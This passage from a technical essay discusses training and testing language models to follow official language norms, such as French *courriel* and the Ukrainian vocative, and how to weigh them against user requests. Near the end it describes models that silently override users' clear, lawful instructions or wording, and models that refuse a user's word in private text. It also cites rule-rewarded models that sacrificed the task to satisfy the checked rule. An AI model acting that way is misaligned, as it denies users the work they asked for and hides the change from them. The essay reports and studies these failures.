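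Liao and Melero then filtered out examples that an earlier SalamandraTA model could already handle. They had it translate each candidate without seeing the glossary, and dropped the examples where it used the required terms anyway. This removed 47.5% of the corpus. To test whether the filter helped, they trained several models on equal amounts of terminology data and varied only the share of hard examples, the ones the earlier model had got wrong. Term accuracy rose from 78.7% with no hard examples to 89.9% when all the examples were hard. Models trained with a quarter hard examples achieved 71% of that gain. But filtering added only 1.3 points over a random sample, because the corpus already contained many hard examples.

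A model that already writes *courriel* in 80% of the letters it generates would learn little from most of them, so a developer would keep the 20% in which it wrote *mail*. Those examples would all teach the model to use the official term, so it also needs examples in which *mail* is the right answer, such as a private message whose author used that word.

The models in this experiment could see the glossary during the test, so they had mostly learned to consult it. Their accuracy in translating into Russian rose by 15.7 points although the terminology data contained no Russian, so they cannot have memorised Russian terms from it.

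### More text and supervised examples

Another option is to continue pretraining on text in the standard variety, which has also helped models adapted to Ukrainian. This text contains official terms in natural sentences, with their plurals and usual surrounding words. But the developer has little control over any particular term, and even official documents often depart from the official list.

Extra training text may also affect only the kind of language it comes from. *The Constitution Speaks Nheengatu* (Carraro, Zevallos et al., 2026) describes a system that translates between Portuguese and Nheengatu, an Amazonian language with 6,000 to 10,000 speakers. With 3,408 more sentence pairs in the training data, about a third of them transcribed conversation, scores on speech rose by 24 to 27 points, while scores on written text changed by less than a point. The scores use chrF++, which measures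 how much a translation overlaps with a human one on a scale of 0 to 100. If French behaves similarly, training on government circulars would have little effect on how a model writes private messages. A developer should want that result when the norm covers only official writing.

Supervised examples are more direct. The developer writes requests along with answers that use the official term, and trains the model to imitate the answers. Carraro and colleagues tried the crudest version, adding 1,027 bare word pairs from a glossary to the training data. The share of terms that the system translated as the glossary required rose from 51.5% to 55.1%. In a later experiment, they picked 43 terms that the system kept getting wrong and generated sentences for each. The 233 sentences that passed their checks raised the share by another 4.2 points, but the researchers had chosen the terms from the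 same test set they used for scoring.

These gains are modest, and imitation has the drawback that the model learns everything in an example answer, including any stiff phrasing. Another model has often written or translated these answers.

### Preference pairs

A developer who already does preference training can add pairs in which the standard form is preferred. Minimal pairs, such as two copies of a letter that differ only in using *courriel* or *mail*, are the cleanest because the model can't learn a preference for length or tone from them instead.

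The developer doesn't need to add many pairs. Suppose raters have compared 1,000 such pairs and picked *mail* in 600. If the developer adds 500 more in which *courriel* always wins, *mail* wins 600 of 1,500, or 40%. With β = 0.1, the trained model would then write *mail* only 0.4% of the time, down from 94%. This would affect private messages too, so some of the added pairs should have *mail* as the winner.

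Glossaries often give several valid translations of a term and leave the choice to context. *Learning to Translate Ambiguous Terminology by Preference Optimization on Post-Edits* (Berger, Eschbach-Dymanus and colleagues, 2025) drew that context from human corrections, treating the editor's term as preferred to the one it replaced. Combined with supervised examples, this significantly improved term accuracy from English to German without a significant loss in general quality. For official French, the corrections that a ministry's editors make to drafts could serve the same purpose. They would show, for instance, when *prospect* is acceptable, which a list of terms can't show well.

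### A reward for the standard form

The developer can also leave the raters' choices alone and add a second reward:

r = r_preference + λ × (1 if the standard form is used)

Here r_preference is the reward model's score, and λ (lambda) sets how much the norm counts. A short program can check the norm term. In the running example, 60% of raters prefer *mail*, which gives it a lead of 0.41 in r_preference. With λ = 0.5, *courriel* has the higher total reward by about 0.095. At β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of *mail*, which were 0.25 before training, by exp(−0.095/0.1), or about 0.39. The new odds are 0.097, which gives *mail* a share of about 9%, compared with about 94% after training on r_preference alone.

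| λ | Share of *mail*, β = 0.1 | Share of *mail*, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 27% |
| 0.2 | 66% | 23% |
| 0.4 | 21% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 19% |
| 1 | under 0.1% | 12% |

The same λ can therefore change a model greatly or barely at all, depending on β. With λ = 0.5, training increases the model's use of *courriel* unless more than 62% of raters prefer *mail*, so whoever sets λ decides how large a majority the institution may overrule. The formula also rewards *courriel* everywhere, so the program should award the bonus only where the norm applies.

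Rare terms are harder to teach than the formula suggests. If a model uses an official term 1% of the time and raters have no preference about it, λ = 0.5 should raise its use to 60% at β = 0.1. But in this kind of training, the model learns from its own answers. If it writes 16 answers to a prompt, there is an 85% chance that none contains the term, which leaves nothing to reward. Training on supervised examples first can make the model use the term more often.

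Liu, Qader and colleagues (2025), in *Lingua Custodia's participation at the WMT 2025 Terminology shared task*, used this order for two small translation models. After supervised training, each model wrote 16 translations per sentence, and the researchers reinforced those that scored above the group's average. The score gave equal weight to similarity to a human translation and to the share of required terms present. For English to German, Qwen's term accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but its general quality score fell from 0.776 to 0.706. Gemma's term accuracy rose almost as much, from 56% to 70%, and its quality score hardly changed (0.792 to 0.787). Because the same reward can affect quality so differently, a developer has to measure the effect each time.

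Their formula can also reward inconsistent terminology. It only checks whether each required term appears, so a translation that used *courriel* once and *mail* five times would get the maximum score. Tencent's *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) describes a check that instead compares the key terms in the output with those in a human translation.

A model can also satisfy the rule and neglect the task. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, 2025) trained models by rewarding them for obeying checkable instructions about length, format and wording. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that never repeats a word, these models tended to prioritize the restriction over the recipe. One model's score on a general chat benchmark fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Pyatkin and colleagues suggest balancing the rule with a preference reward, which supports keeping the first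 half of the combined formula.

### Keeping the language natural

Someone or something still has to judge the rest of the answer, and for many languages no available model writes well enough to be an obvious choice. Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in Norwegian in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*. They briefly trained NorMistral, a model with extensive Norwegian pretraining, on 1,000 English conversations to teach it the question-and-answer format. NorMistral then wrote eight answers to each Norwegian prompt. A second model, Mistral Nemo, graded the answers for overall quality, and further training made the better-graded ones more likely.

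Mistral Nemo writes poor Norwegian, but NorMistral was trained on its grades, not on its text. Five native speakers compared the resulting model with a NorMistral trained on machine-translated example answers, and judged the model trained on grades more fluent in 67.5% of comparisons, counting ties as half. Against Mistral Nemo itself, the figure was 91.8%.

The researchers repeated the training with eight different judges and found almost no relation between a judge's fluency and the trained model's (correlation 0.067). Qwen 2.5 14B scored 39 for fluency, while the model it graded scored 93. Translated text did more harm. Translating even the 1,000 opening conversations into Norwegian lowered the final score from 94.2 to 91.0. These scores come from an automatic scorer, which matched the native speakers' consensus in 85.5% of clear cases.

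The grader doesn't need to be a good writer, which is encouraging for a developer who wants to enforce a norm without making the language stilted. But fluency here means what sounds natural to native speakers, and *mail* sounds natural to many French speakers. The method also works by preserving what the model already does, so a developer would need something more to introduce a term that the model never writes.

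### Official terms in the prompt

Putting the terms in the prompt does not change the model's weights. The developer can correct the list in an afternoon, and a user can inspect it. *TermJudge* (2026) tested eight systems translating academic documents, and adding a glossary to the prompt improved terminology in every comparison.

The main competition in this field is the terminology task at the Conference on Machine Translation. For the 2026 edition, WMT (2026) gave participants documents of about 2,000 words and one glossary for the whole collection. Liao and Melero report the scores of the eight submissions, out of 22, that used the required terms most often. Five of them are shown here with the human translation:

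| Translation | Terms, English to Polish | Terms, Spanish to Basque | Average | General quality (chrF++) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 93.6% | 99.1% | 96.4% | 100 |
| Agentic-OPUS | 95.4% | 96.0% | 95.7% | 75.3 |
| Cozy | 93.6% | 96.4% | 95.0% | 75.6 |
| TaT | 97.2% | 91.7% | 94.5% | 73.7 |
| SalamandraTA | 93.2% | 95.2% | 94.2% | 74.6 |
| CUNI-UFAL | 91.6% | 95.2% | 93.4% | 74.4 |

The human translation scores 100 for quality because the others are compared with it. For Polish, the human translators used the required glossary term in 93.6% of cases, and some systems used it more often. Some of the human departures may be mistakes, but *TermJudge* points out that translators routinely vary their terms for valid reasons, so a system that always used the required term could be worse than one that used it in 94% of cases.

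The best system in the 2025 edition scored 99.1%, but on other languages and an easier test. The organisers consider whole documents much harder than single sentences, and scientific Turkish seems harder still. According to GGLab's *Sigturk Shared Task Eacl26* (2026), a small specialised model beat GPT-5.2 at correcting translations with a glossary, but models still followed expert terms much less well than human experts did.

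Outside translation, the hard part is finding the right entries. For translation, SalamandraTA's developers split each document into chunks of roughly 500 words and supply only the entries whose source term occurs in the chunk, because a long list distracts the model. But a request to "let my colleague know the contract went out" doesn't contain the word "email", even though the answer might. The program would have to predict that or include thousands of official terms with every request.

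### Forcing terms during decoding

Decoding is the step in which a model picks its words one after another. In constrained decoding, software rejects any output that lacks the required term. This comes closest to guaranteeing that the term appears. Carraro and colleagues' system included 164 of the 165 required terms.

On articles from the Brazilian constitution, the share of terms translated as required rose from 62.6% without constraints to 83.3% with the best setting, while general quality, measured by chrF++, fell only slightly, from 30.2 to 29.4. But 8.2% of the outputs repeated a phrase over and over, compared with 1.7% in ordinary decoding. This barely affected the quality score, because chrF++ penalizes repetition so lightly that a perfect translation pasted three times in a row would still score 71.

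Carraro and colleagues partly fixed the problem by detecting the loops and translating those sentences again without constraints. Loops fell to 0.9% of outputs, and term use settled at 77.3%. *It Takes Two* (Jaswal, 2025) also found that a language model translated better when it could handle terms flexibly, according to context, than when terms were strictly enforced. Forcing a term probably makes most sense in text such as a standard contract clause, where the wording is fixed and someone will read the result.

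### When general quality and terminology diverge

Developers usually keep whichever version of a model scores best overall, which may not be the one that follows the norm most closely. Carraro and colleagues trained their main system for 20,000 steps, then extended the run to 30,000 and averaged the last two versions. This raised chrF++ from 31.7 to 32.8 on constitutional text and from 45.2 to 47.5 on speech, but the share of correct terms fell from 47.8% to 44.4%. This was a single run, and the gain on constitutional text is within the margin of error, so the size of the trade-off is uncertain. Hauksdóttir and Steingrímsson (2025) found a similar mismatch in Icelandic translations of official European documents, where the system that handled terms best didn't score especially well on general translation.

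Nheengatu also has at least four spelling traditions and no settled standard, a problem that no choice of λ can solve. About 14% of the word forms in the training data have more than one spelling, and these forms make up 70% of running text. Whichever spelling the system uses will look odd to some readers. Converting the training text to a single spelling didn't improve the scores, so Carraro and colleagues kept the original spellings and labelled each sentence pair with its tradition. They propose control codes, which are tags at the start of a request that set the spelling tradition of the output, and they want the community to decide how to use these codes.

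They haven't tested codes for spelling, but they did try a tag for conversation, which raised the score on speech by 2.3 points and lowered the score on constitutional text by 0.7. When they left the tag off, the speech score dropped sharply to 26 because the model had come to depend on the tag. The same could happen with tags for Quebec and France, since most users wouldn't think to add one. A developer would also need to train on many untagged requests.

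### How the failures show

The program that checks for a term may miss its inflected forms. A search for *courriel* finds *courriels*, but a search for *courrier électronique* doesn't find *courriers électroniques*, because the *s* in *courriers* breaks the match. In a test, this error understates the model's performance. Carraro and colleagues examined all 34 cases in which adding terms to the prompt changed their checker's result. Of the 26 apparent gains, 24 fitted the sentence grammatically, and only one of the eight apparent losses was real. The error does more damage in a reward, because a model that gets no reward for a correct plural may start avoiding plurals. A high score on singulars and a low one on plurals suggests this problem. Reducing words to their dictionary form before comparing them prevents many of these errors, though it can also hide bad grammar.

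Words with two meanings cause the opposite error, in which the checker flags correct usage. *Mail* is also an old French word for a tree-lined public walk, so a model with a strong penalty on *mail* might replace it with *courriel* (email) in a sentence about such a walk. Developers can catch this by testing the model on ordinary texts that use the other meaning.

A glossary can also cause problems when it gives two terms the same translation. The Polish glossary at WMT did this for "boot lid" and "trunk lid", so "both the boot lid and the trunk lid" was translated as the same phrase twice. An editor would change one of them, and the automatic quality score that Liao and Melero used was also higher with that change, although the change breaks the glossary. They accepted an automatic edit only if it raised the quality score without lowering term accuracy, but they consider the ideal translation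 of such sentences an open question.

Official terms can also turn up where they don't belong. If a user asks a model to quote a colleague who wrote *je t'envoie un mail*, changing the last word falsifies the quotation, yet a simple rule check would reward the change. Comparing quoted passages with their originals would catch it. Misplaced official terms are harder to catch in informal speech, where they aren't strictly wrong. In the larger Nheengatu model, supplying glossary terms raised the score on constitutional text by 0.55 points but lowered it on conversation by 0.95. Carraro and colleagues decided to supply them only for constitutional text.

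Finally, gains on listed items may not carry over to unlisted ones. Pyatkin and colleagues found that many models scored over 80% on a popular benchmark with 25 kinds of checkable instruction, while leading models of 2025, such as GPT-4.1, scored below 50% on 58 new kinds. Training on a wider variety of instructions raised one model's score on the new kinds from 28.9% to 45.9%, still far below its 92.2% on the familiar ones. *VerIF* (2025) reports better transfer to new instructions when a reasoning model checks whatever a simple program can't.

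For vocabulary, some of this gap is unavoidable, because knowing that software is *logiciel* doesn't help anyone work out that email is *courriel*. A model trained on a few hundred official terms might instead learn to avoid English words in general, and start inventing French ones or correcting *prospect*, which the commission accepts. To check, a developer can hold some terms back from training and test the model on them with and without the official list in the prompt. A model that succeeds only with the list has learned to consult it, which is probably more useful than memorization for terms that may change next year.

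## Testing whether a model follows the standard

A developer who has trained a model to write *courriel* can test it in two ways, and the same model can pass one test and fail the other. In the first, the developer takes a minimal pair, such as *je t'envoie un courriel* and *je t'envoie un mail*, and checks which sentence the model gives the higher probability. In the second, the developer shows the model both sentences and asks which is correct.

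### Comparing probabilities

A language model gives each token, meaning a word or piece of a word, a probability based on the ones before it. Adding up the logarithms of these probabilities gives a score for the whole sentence:

log P(s) = log p(t₁) + log p(t₂ | t₁) + … + log p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Here, s is the sentence, t₁ to tₙ are its tokens, and the vertical bar means "given". The model passes if the standard sentence has the higher score.

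These logarithms are negative, so a longer sentence tends to score lower. Researchers often correct for this by dividing the score by the number of tokens. Suppose the standard sentence has five tokens and scores −14, while the non-standard one has four tokens and scores −12. The non-standard sentence has the higher total, even though its average of −3 per token is lower than the standard sentence's −2.8. The model would write the sentence with the higher total more often, so totals are the better guide to its default.

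*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) explains why the sentences have to come in pairs. A sentence's probability depends on its message as well as its grammar. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gave "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", because people seldom write about several moons. If both sentences in a pair have nearly the same message, the effect of the message mostly cancels out, leaving the effect of the error.

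This argument assumes that errors are rare. That is reasonable for a slip like "The moon emerge", but a codified norm may forbid what most people write. Suppose people use either the official form or a single rival. A model that reproduced their usage exactly would give the two forms probabilities in the same ratio. It would pass if people used the official form more than half the time and fail if they used it less, so a model can fail because it has learned usage accurately. The test also doesn't measure partial progress. Training that raised a model's use of *courriel* from 5% to 45% would leave its score on that pair at zero.

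### Asking the model

To answer a question about whether a sentence is correct, a model has to know the language, understand what "correct" means and report its judgement in the requested form. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared asking such questions with measuring the probabilities that models assign to text, using six models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families. Probabilities generally gave results as good or better, so a wrong answer to a question is weak evidence that the model hasn't learned the rule.

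Those models are old, and a newer one may well understand the question. A model can also state a codified norm correctly without following it. For example, a model trained on the *Journal officiel* may answer that *courriel* is the official term but still write *mail*.

### The Ukrainian minimal pairs

The fullest comparison of the two methods on an official standard is *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych, 2026). It tested 19 open models of up to 12 billion parameters on 1,444 minimal pairs, which the researchers generated from templates and word lists. Ukraine's official 2019 orthography determined the right answer for 1,200 pairs. The other 244 concern calques (expressions modelled on Russian) and the case a verb requires. An orthography doesn't cover these, so the researchers relied on usage handbooks. The handbooks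 are respected, but individual authors wrote them, so those pairs test something weaker than a codified norm.

Two of the researchers, both native speakers, checked 368 pairs without seeing the answer key. They agreed with each other 98.1% of the time, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.963 (kappa corrects for chance agreement, and 1 is perfect). They both rejected the key's answer on only four pairs. The key therefore matches what these speakers consider correct, although they may not always write that way themselves.

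The table gives the share of pairs that the models got right, averaged over all 19:

| Phenomenon | Asked directly | Probability | Probability per token | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.838 | 0.951 | 0.886 | 300 |
| Adjective agreement | 0.785 | 0.869 | 0.822 | 300 |
| Numeral and noun | 0.756 | 0.845 | 0.839 | 300 |
| Calques | 0.681 | 0.773 | 0.649 | 184 |
| Case after a verb | 0.648 | 0.768 | 0.664 | 60 |
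| Vocative | 0.325 | 0.153 | 0.323 | 300 |

Ukrainian uses the vocative form of a name to address someone. When a speaker asks a man called Oleh to come in, the standard requires *Olezhe, zaidy*, but many people say *Oleh, zaidy*, with the ordinary nominative. Guessing would score 0.5, so the models' score of 0.153 means that they systematically favoured the nominative. The 16 models without special training in Ukrainian averaged 0.079, and the best of them reached only 0.267.

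Vocatives are about half a token longer than nominatives on average, which explains part of the result. But dividing by length raises the average only to 0.323, and it lowers the scores on everything else.

The calques also show the effect of common usage. Of the 46 expressions tested, half scored above 0.888, and only seven scored below 0.5. One of the seven was "to raise an issue", for which the handbooks prescribe *porushyty pytannia* but journalists commonly write *pidniaty pytannia*. Babarytskyi and colleagues conclude that models fail where the non-standard form is more common. They infer this from the list of failures and don't give frequency counts, but the uptake calculation predicts the same pattern.

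Instruction tuning did not help. The probability score fell in five of the six models tested before and after tuning. The largest drop was from 0.684 to 0.578, in the smallest Llama model.

### Models that answer by position

When Babarytskyi and colleagues asked the models directly, they labelled the two sentences A and B, asked which one followed the norms of standard Ukrainian, and then asked again with the sentences swapped. A model that judges the sentences should switch letters. Order consistency measures how often this happens:

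order consistency = pairs where the model picks the same sentence both times / all pairs

A model that picked letters at random would score about 0.5, and one that always answered A would score 0. The average was 0.242, and ten of the 19 models scored below 0.05. Those ten nearly always gave the same letter regardless of which sentence it stood for.

The researchers calculated accuracy from the margin, which is the log-probability of the letter for the standard sentence minus that of the other letter. They averaged the margins from the two orders and counted the pair as correct if the average was above zero. Suppose the margin is +3 when the standard sentence is A and −2 when it is B. The model answers A both times, but the average is +0.5, so the pair counts as correct.

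This explains how the base version of Gemma 3 12B, which has had no instruction tuning, could have an accuracy of 0.846 with an order consistency of only 0.19. The accuracy must reflect something about the sentences, because if the model ignored them, its two margins would cancel out and its accuracy would be no better than chance. Babarytskyi and colleagues therefore go too far in treating such scores as a product of position preference and no evidence about grammar. But the model's preference for a letter was usually stronger than the effect of the sentences, so asking it only once would mostly give an answer determined by the order.

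All four models that met the researchers' threshold for comparing the two methods, an order consistency above 0.6, were instruction-tuned. For three of them, asking the model directly and checking its probabilities gave statistically indistinguishable results. The fourth, Gemma 3 4B, did slightly better on probabilities. The instruction-tuned version of Lapa, a Ukrainian model, fell just below the threshold at 0.57. It was right on 98.6% of pairs when asked and 88.6% by probability, so it may be better at identifying what follows the norm than at following it.

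These figures come from one question template, and examples in the prompt or room to reason could make the answers more consistent.

### What adaptation to Ukrainian changed

Two of the Ukrainian models can be compared with the models they were built from. Lapa 12B is Gemma 3 12B with further pretraining on Ukrainian text, and MamayLM is a similar adaptation of Gemma 3 4B. These are their probability scores:

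| Phenomenon | Gemma 3 12B | Lapa 12B | Gemma 3 4B | MamayLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| Case after a verb | 0.783 | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.733 |
| Calques | 0.853 | 0.951 | 0.772 | 0.940 |
| Vocative | 0.267 | 0.560 | 0.247 | 0.510 |
| All pairs | 0.801 | 0.889 | 0.766 | 0.868 |

Lapa got 164 pairs right that Gemma had got wrong, but missed 37 that Gemma had got right. The evidence from MamayLM is harder to interpret because its developers also merged several models. The fall in its score for case after a verb could be chance, since only 60 pairs test it.

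When the sentence scores are divided by length, Lapa's vocative score rises to 0.950, while the other models still average only 0.227. This is good evidence that the other models' failure isn't just an effect of longer words. On total probability, Lapa favoured the vocative in only 56% of pairs, so its score of 0.950 doesn't mean that it would use the vocative 95% of the time.

The adaptation texts were large collections of Ukrainian web pages that nobody had selected for following the standard. They helped most with forms that Ukrainians write often but that were rare in multilingual models' training data. The score for *porushyty pytannia* rose only from 0.16 to 0.25, plausibly because Ukrainian writers often depart from the handbooks on this expression. The second figure rests on just 12 results (three adapted models and four sentences). Babarytskyi and colleagues suggest checking the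 model's finished text against a list of the few expressions that adaptation doesn't fix.

### Larger models and broader tests

The study provides little evidence about the strongest current models. It covered small and medium-sized models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, and outsiders usually can't get the probabilities this test needs from the leading commercial models. Among the base versions of Gemma 3, the vocative score rose from 0.03 at 1 billion parameters to 0.27 at 12 billion, so much larger models might do better. A developer could check by having a commercial model write messages to people called Oleh and counting the vocatives.

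Other tests do include large models. *Toward a Gold-Standard Benchmark for Evaluating Ukrainian Language Proficiency in LLMs* (Galeshchuk, Maksymiuk and colleagues, 2026) uses 347 multiple-choice questions on grammar, spelling and vocabulary. Professional linguists prepared them with Ukraine's National Commission for State Language Standards, which gives the test an unusually close connection to a norm-setting body. The commission approves language standards and runs the language exams for officials. Yuliia Chernobrov, who signed its report on 2025, *Звіт про виконання Плану роботи Національної комісії зі стандартів державної мови* (2026), also co-authored the test.

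The smaller models got at most 42.1% of the questions right, and the large ones up to 59.6%. These questions are harder than the minimal pairs, on which the models scored much higher. Each asks which of four or five rows contains only correct forms, so guessing gives about 22%, and answering may take up to a dozen separate judgements. A model that judged each form correctly 95% of the time would get all twelve right in only 54% of questions (0.95¹²), though it could sometimes find the right row despite a mistake. The test is a reasonable measure of overall proficiency, but you can't tell from a wrong answer which form the model misjudged.

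*How Far Can Prompting Go for Minimal-Edit Ukrainian Grammatical Error Correction?* (Karpo and Chernodub, 2026) tested 11 commercial models on correcting Ukrainian text. The models were scored with F0.5, which combines the share of a model's changes that are right with the share of errors it fixes, giving more weight to the share of right changes. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 69.22, close to the 73.14 of the best system trained specially for the task. All the models did best with detailed instructions in Ukrainian. Karpo and Chernodub also found five recurring ways models changed text that needed no correction.

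### A test from Quebec's language office

In *QFrBLiMP*, Beauchemin, Veilleux and colleagues (2025) present a similar set of minimal pairs for Quebec French. They took 1,761 pairs, covering 20 grammatical phenomena, from an advice site run by the Office québécois de la langue française (OQLF), which shows correct examples in green and incorrect ones in red. They scored 77 open models of up to about 72 billion parameters by perplexity, exp(−log P(s) / n). The sentence with the lower perplexity always has the higher log-probability per token.

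They also asked twelve native speakers, all students, to choose the grammatical sentence in every pair. The Ukrainian study has nothing comparable, since its two raters only checked the key. The table shows how often the speakers' majority choice and one of the largest models matched the office:

| Phenomenon | Speakers' majority | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Verb endings *-é* and *-er*, which sound alike | 93% | 99% |
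| Limits on moving words out of a noun phrase | 73% | 90% |
| Word meaning | 81% | 65% |
| Prepositions left without a noun | 84% | 60% |

In the second row, most speakers chose the sentence that the office considers wrong in 16 of the 60 pairs. They may have made mistakes, or the office's rule may differ from what Quebecers accept, and the votes alone don't show which. The models agree with the office more often than the speakers do on such items, which Beauchemin and colleagues describe less accurately as outperforming people. This agreement is a success if the office's norm is the alignment target, but it doesn't show that the models know Quebec French better than Quebecers do.

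The advice site is public, so the models may have seen the test sentences during pretraining. To rule this out, a developer would have to write new sentences that apply the same rules.

### Correct text and good text

A model can follow every spelling rule and still write badly. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, by Park and Han (2026), reanalyses a study in which three students of Korean language and literature marked 30 argumentative essays. School pupils wrote six of the essays, and four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, wrote 24. The models' essays averaged 71.79 points out of 100, and the pupils' averaged 53.44.

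Every reader gave every model essay the maximum score for spelling norms, and nearly always gave the maximum for suitably formal language. These two criteria account for 44.7% of the models' lead. The pupils averaged 3.89 points for natural Korean phrasing, while the four models ranged from 2.22 to 3.06. The pupils also scored higher for creative content.

The readers agreed much less about phrasing than about total scores (0.231 compared with 0.821, where 1 is perfect agreement). They had helped write the marking scheme after learning which essays in an earlier batch came from models, and they guessed the source of each essay as they marked it, so they could have marked down phrasing just because it reminded them of a chatbot. The study does show that prose with a perfect spelling score can still seem unnatural to some readers. It can't establish that current models write unnatural Korean,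 because it used six pupils' essays and models from around 2024.

*Semantic Fidelity Versus Literary Quality* (Chaplynskyi, Kulynych and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in Ukrainian with newer systems. It compared seven human translations of *Animal Farm* with versions by GPT-5.2, DeepL and Lapa. Automatic quality measures ranked the machine translations highest, but these translations had a less varied vocabulary and used 2.6 times fewer diminutives, the affectionate or belittling word forms that are common in Ukrainian. No rule requires a diminutive, so a test of correctness wouldn't detect that they are missing. Human judges were split between the two kinds of translation.

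### Forms that the tests leave out

Babarytskyi and colleagues excluded any form on which their sources disagreed, and any pair whose members differed only in nuance. The four pairs that both raters rejected contrasted two words for "probably", *imovirno* and *virohidno*, so the researchers dropped that contrast. These exclusions are sensible because a minimal pair must have one right answer, but they mean a high score shows only that a model follows the settled part of the standard.

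For French terminology, a test built this way would probably drop *wokisme*, on which the terminology commission and the dictionaries differ, and would exclude tolerated variants like *prospect*. A model could get every remaining pair right and still needlessly replace *prospect* in a user's text, the kind of overcorrection that Karpo and Chernodub observed.

The pairs also lack context, so each has to treat one form as simply wrong. A better test would put the same two sentences in a ministry's letter and in a message between friends, and measure how far the model's preference shifts:

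shift = [log P(*courriel*) − log P(*mail*)] in the letter − [log P(*courriel*) − log P(*mail*)] between friends

P is the probability of the sentence with that word. A model that learned the term but not where it applies would have a shift near zero, even if it passed every ordinary pair.

For contested forms, a developer could keep a separate set of items, record what each authority says, and report how often the model's answers match each one. This would show users whose advice the model tends to follow, without giving it a pass or a fail. The developer would also have to date each answer, because the rules can change. *План роботи Національної комісії зі стандартів державної мови на 2026 рік*, the work plan of Ukraine's language commission, includes setting up a working group in 2026 on problem areas of the orthography and identifying rules that need clarifying or changing. That orthography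 provides the answers for 1,200 of the Ukrainian pairs.

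## When a user wants something other than the standard

Suppose a user in Lyon asks an assistant to write a message to a friend using *mail* instead of *courriel*, the official term. The developer needs a rule for whether the assistant should follow the user's request or use the official term.

### Four precedence rules

At least four rules are possible:

- Fixed standard: the model always writes the official form, whatever the user asks for.
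- Overridable default: the model writes the official form until the user asks for something else.
- Listed settings: the official form is compulsory in certain settings, such as official documents, schoolwork and safety-critical terms, and users choose everywhere else.
- User's variety: the model writes the kind of language that the user writes.

A fixed standard is the easiest to test, and it suits an organisation that wants one term in all its letters. But it is stricter than most institutions. The French state is not allowed to impose official terms on private people, so a model that refused to use the word *mail* in a user's message to a friend would enforce a duty that the user doesn't have.

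A default that users can override leaves the choice to them and introduces people to official terms they may not know. But users can't ask for a form they have never heard of, and many people never change a default. The developer also has to decide what counts as asking for another form. If typing "mail" in a request is enough, the model will seldom use the official term.

Listing the settings where the standard applies comes closest to how institutions write their norms, since the French terms bind state services and the German spelling rules bind schools. But somebody has to draw up the list, and the model has to recognise the setting from a request that may be only one line long.

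A model that writes in the user's own variety of a language helps people whose variety the standard leaves out. But it can misidentify that variety when it has only a few lines of text, and it may copy mistakes that a learner wants to correct.

### Four cases

The rules give different results when a user's request or habits conflict with the standard:

| Case | Fixed standard | Overridable default | Listed settings | User's variety |
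|---|---|---|---|---|
| A French civil servant asks for *mail* in a draft decree | *courriel* | *mail* | *courriel* | *mail* |
| A Ukrainian pupil who says *Oleh, zaidy* asks for the correct way to call Oleh in | *Olezhe* | *Olezhe* | *Olezhe* | *Oleh* |
| A novelist, writing to the model in standard German, asks for dialogue in dialect | standard German | dialect | dialect | standard German |
| A French user asks for the pronoun *iel* in a private message about a colleague | *il* or *elle* | *iel* | *iel* | *iel* |

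In the civil servant's case, letting the user override the default produces a draft that breaks the state's own rule. If the ministry provides the assistant, it can prevent this by telling the assistant to use official terms and not letting staff override that instruction. The model then follows an employer's instruction and doesn't have to enforce the law on its own initiative. A general chatbot can't confirm who the user is or what the draft is for, so it should probably write *mail* and mention the duty to use *courriel*, which is still the civil servant's.

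The pupil wants to know the standard, so three of the rules give the same answer. Following the user's variety fails only if the model applies it to the answer as well as the style. A model could chat in the pupil's everyday Ukrainian and still answer *Olezhe*. The model's own tendencies are a bigger risk, because most of the models that Babarytskyi and colleagues tested strongly favoured *Oleh*.

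The novelist needs the character's dialect, which the model can't infer from how the novelist writes. Another character may need a different dialect, so the model has to follow the request instead of copying the user.

A fixed standard that excludes *iel* makes the model choose between *il* and *elle*, and either could misdescribe the colleague. The colleague arguably has a stronger claim than the user or the Académie française to decide which pronoun is used, but none of the four rules mentions the colleague. If the user had asked for *il* for someone who goes by *iel*, deferring to the user would have been wrong because it would have disregarded that person's choice.

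### Using a form and reporting its status

A model can write what the user wants and still say truthfully what the standard is. For example, it can use *iel* throughout a message and, if the user asks, explain that the Robert dictionaries include the word but the Académie does not accept it. This resolves much of the conflict, but not for the decree, because its readers will see *mail* without the advice that came with the draft.

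When a model tells a user about a standard, it has to be exact. Saying "*mail* is incorrect" about a private message is misleading, whereas "the terminology commission recommends *courriel*, and state services must use it" is accurate. Volunteering this information makes sense when the user may not know the standard and somebody will hold them to it, as in a public tender or an exam. The model needs to mention it only once, and doesn't need to mention it to the novelist at all.

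The opposite failure is to replace the user's word without mentioning it. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) tests whether 15 models silently override clear, lawful instructions in business tasks, including drafting payment terms that the parties have already negotiated. A French speaker would probably notice *courriel* where they had asked for *mail*, but someone who requested a text in a language they barely read would not.

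### What developers' specifications say

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how their models should behave, and both leave most choices of wording to the user.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them. Below them are OpenAI's system rules, then instructions from developers who build on the model, then those from users, and finally guidelines. A user has to override a user-level default explicitly, but context can override a guideline. For instance, asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing.

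The level of an instruction can greatly affect how many users get the official term. Suppose 70% of users type *mail* in their requests, including 5% of all users who explicitly ask the model to use that word. If *courriel* were a user-level default, 95% of users would get it. If it were a guideline and typing *mail* counted as context, only 30% would. OpenAI prefers to put as many instructions as possible at the guideline level to avoid being paternalistic.

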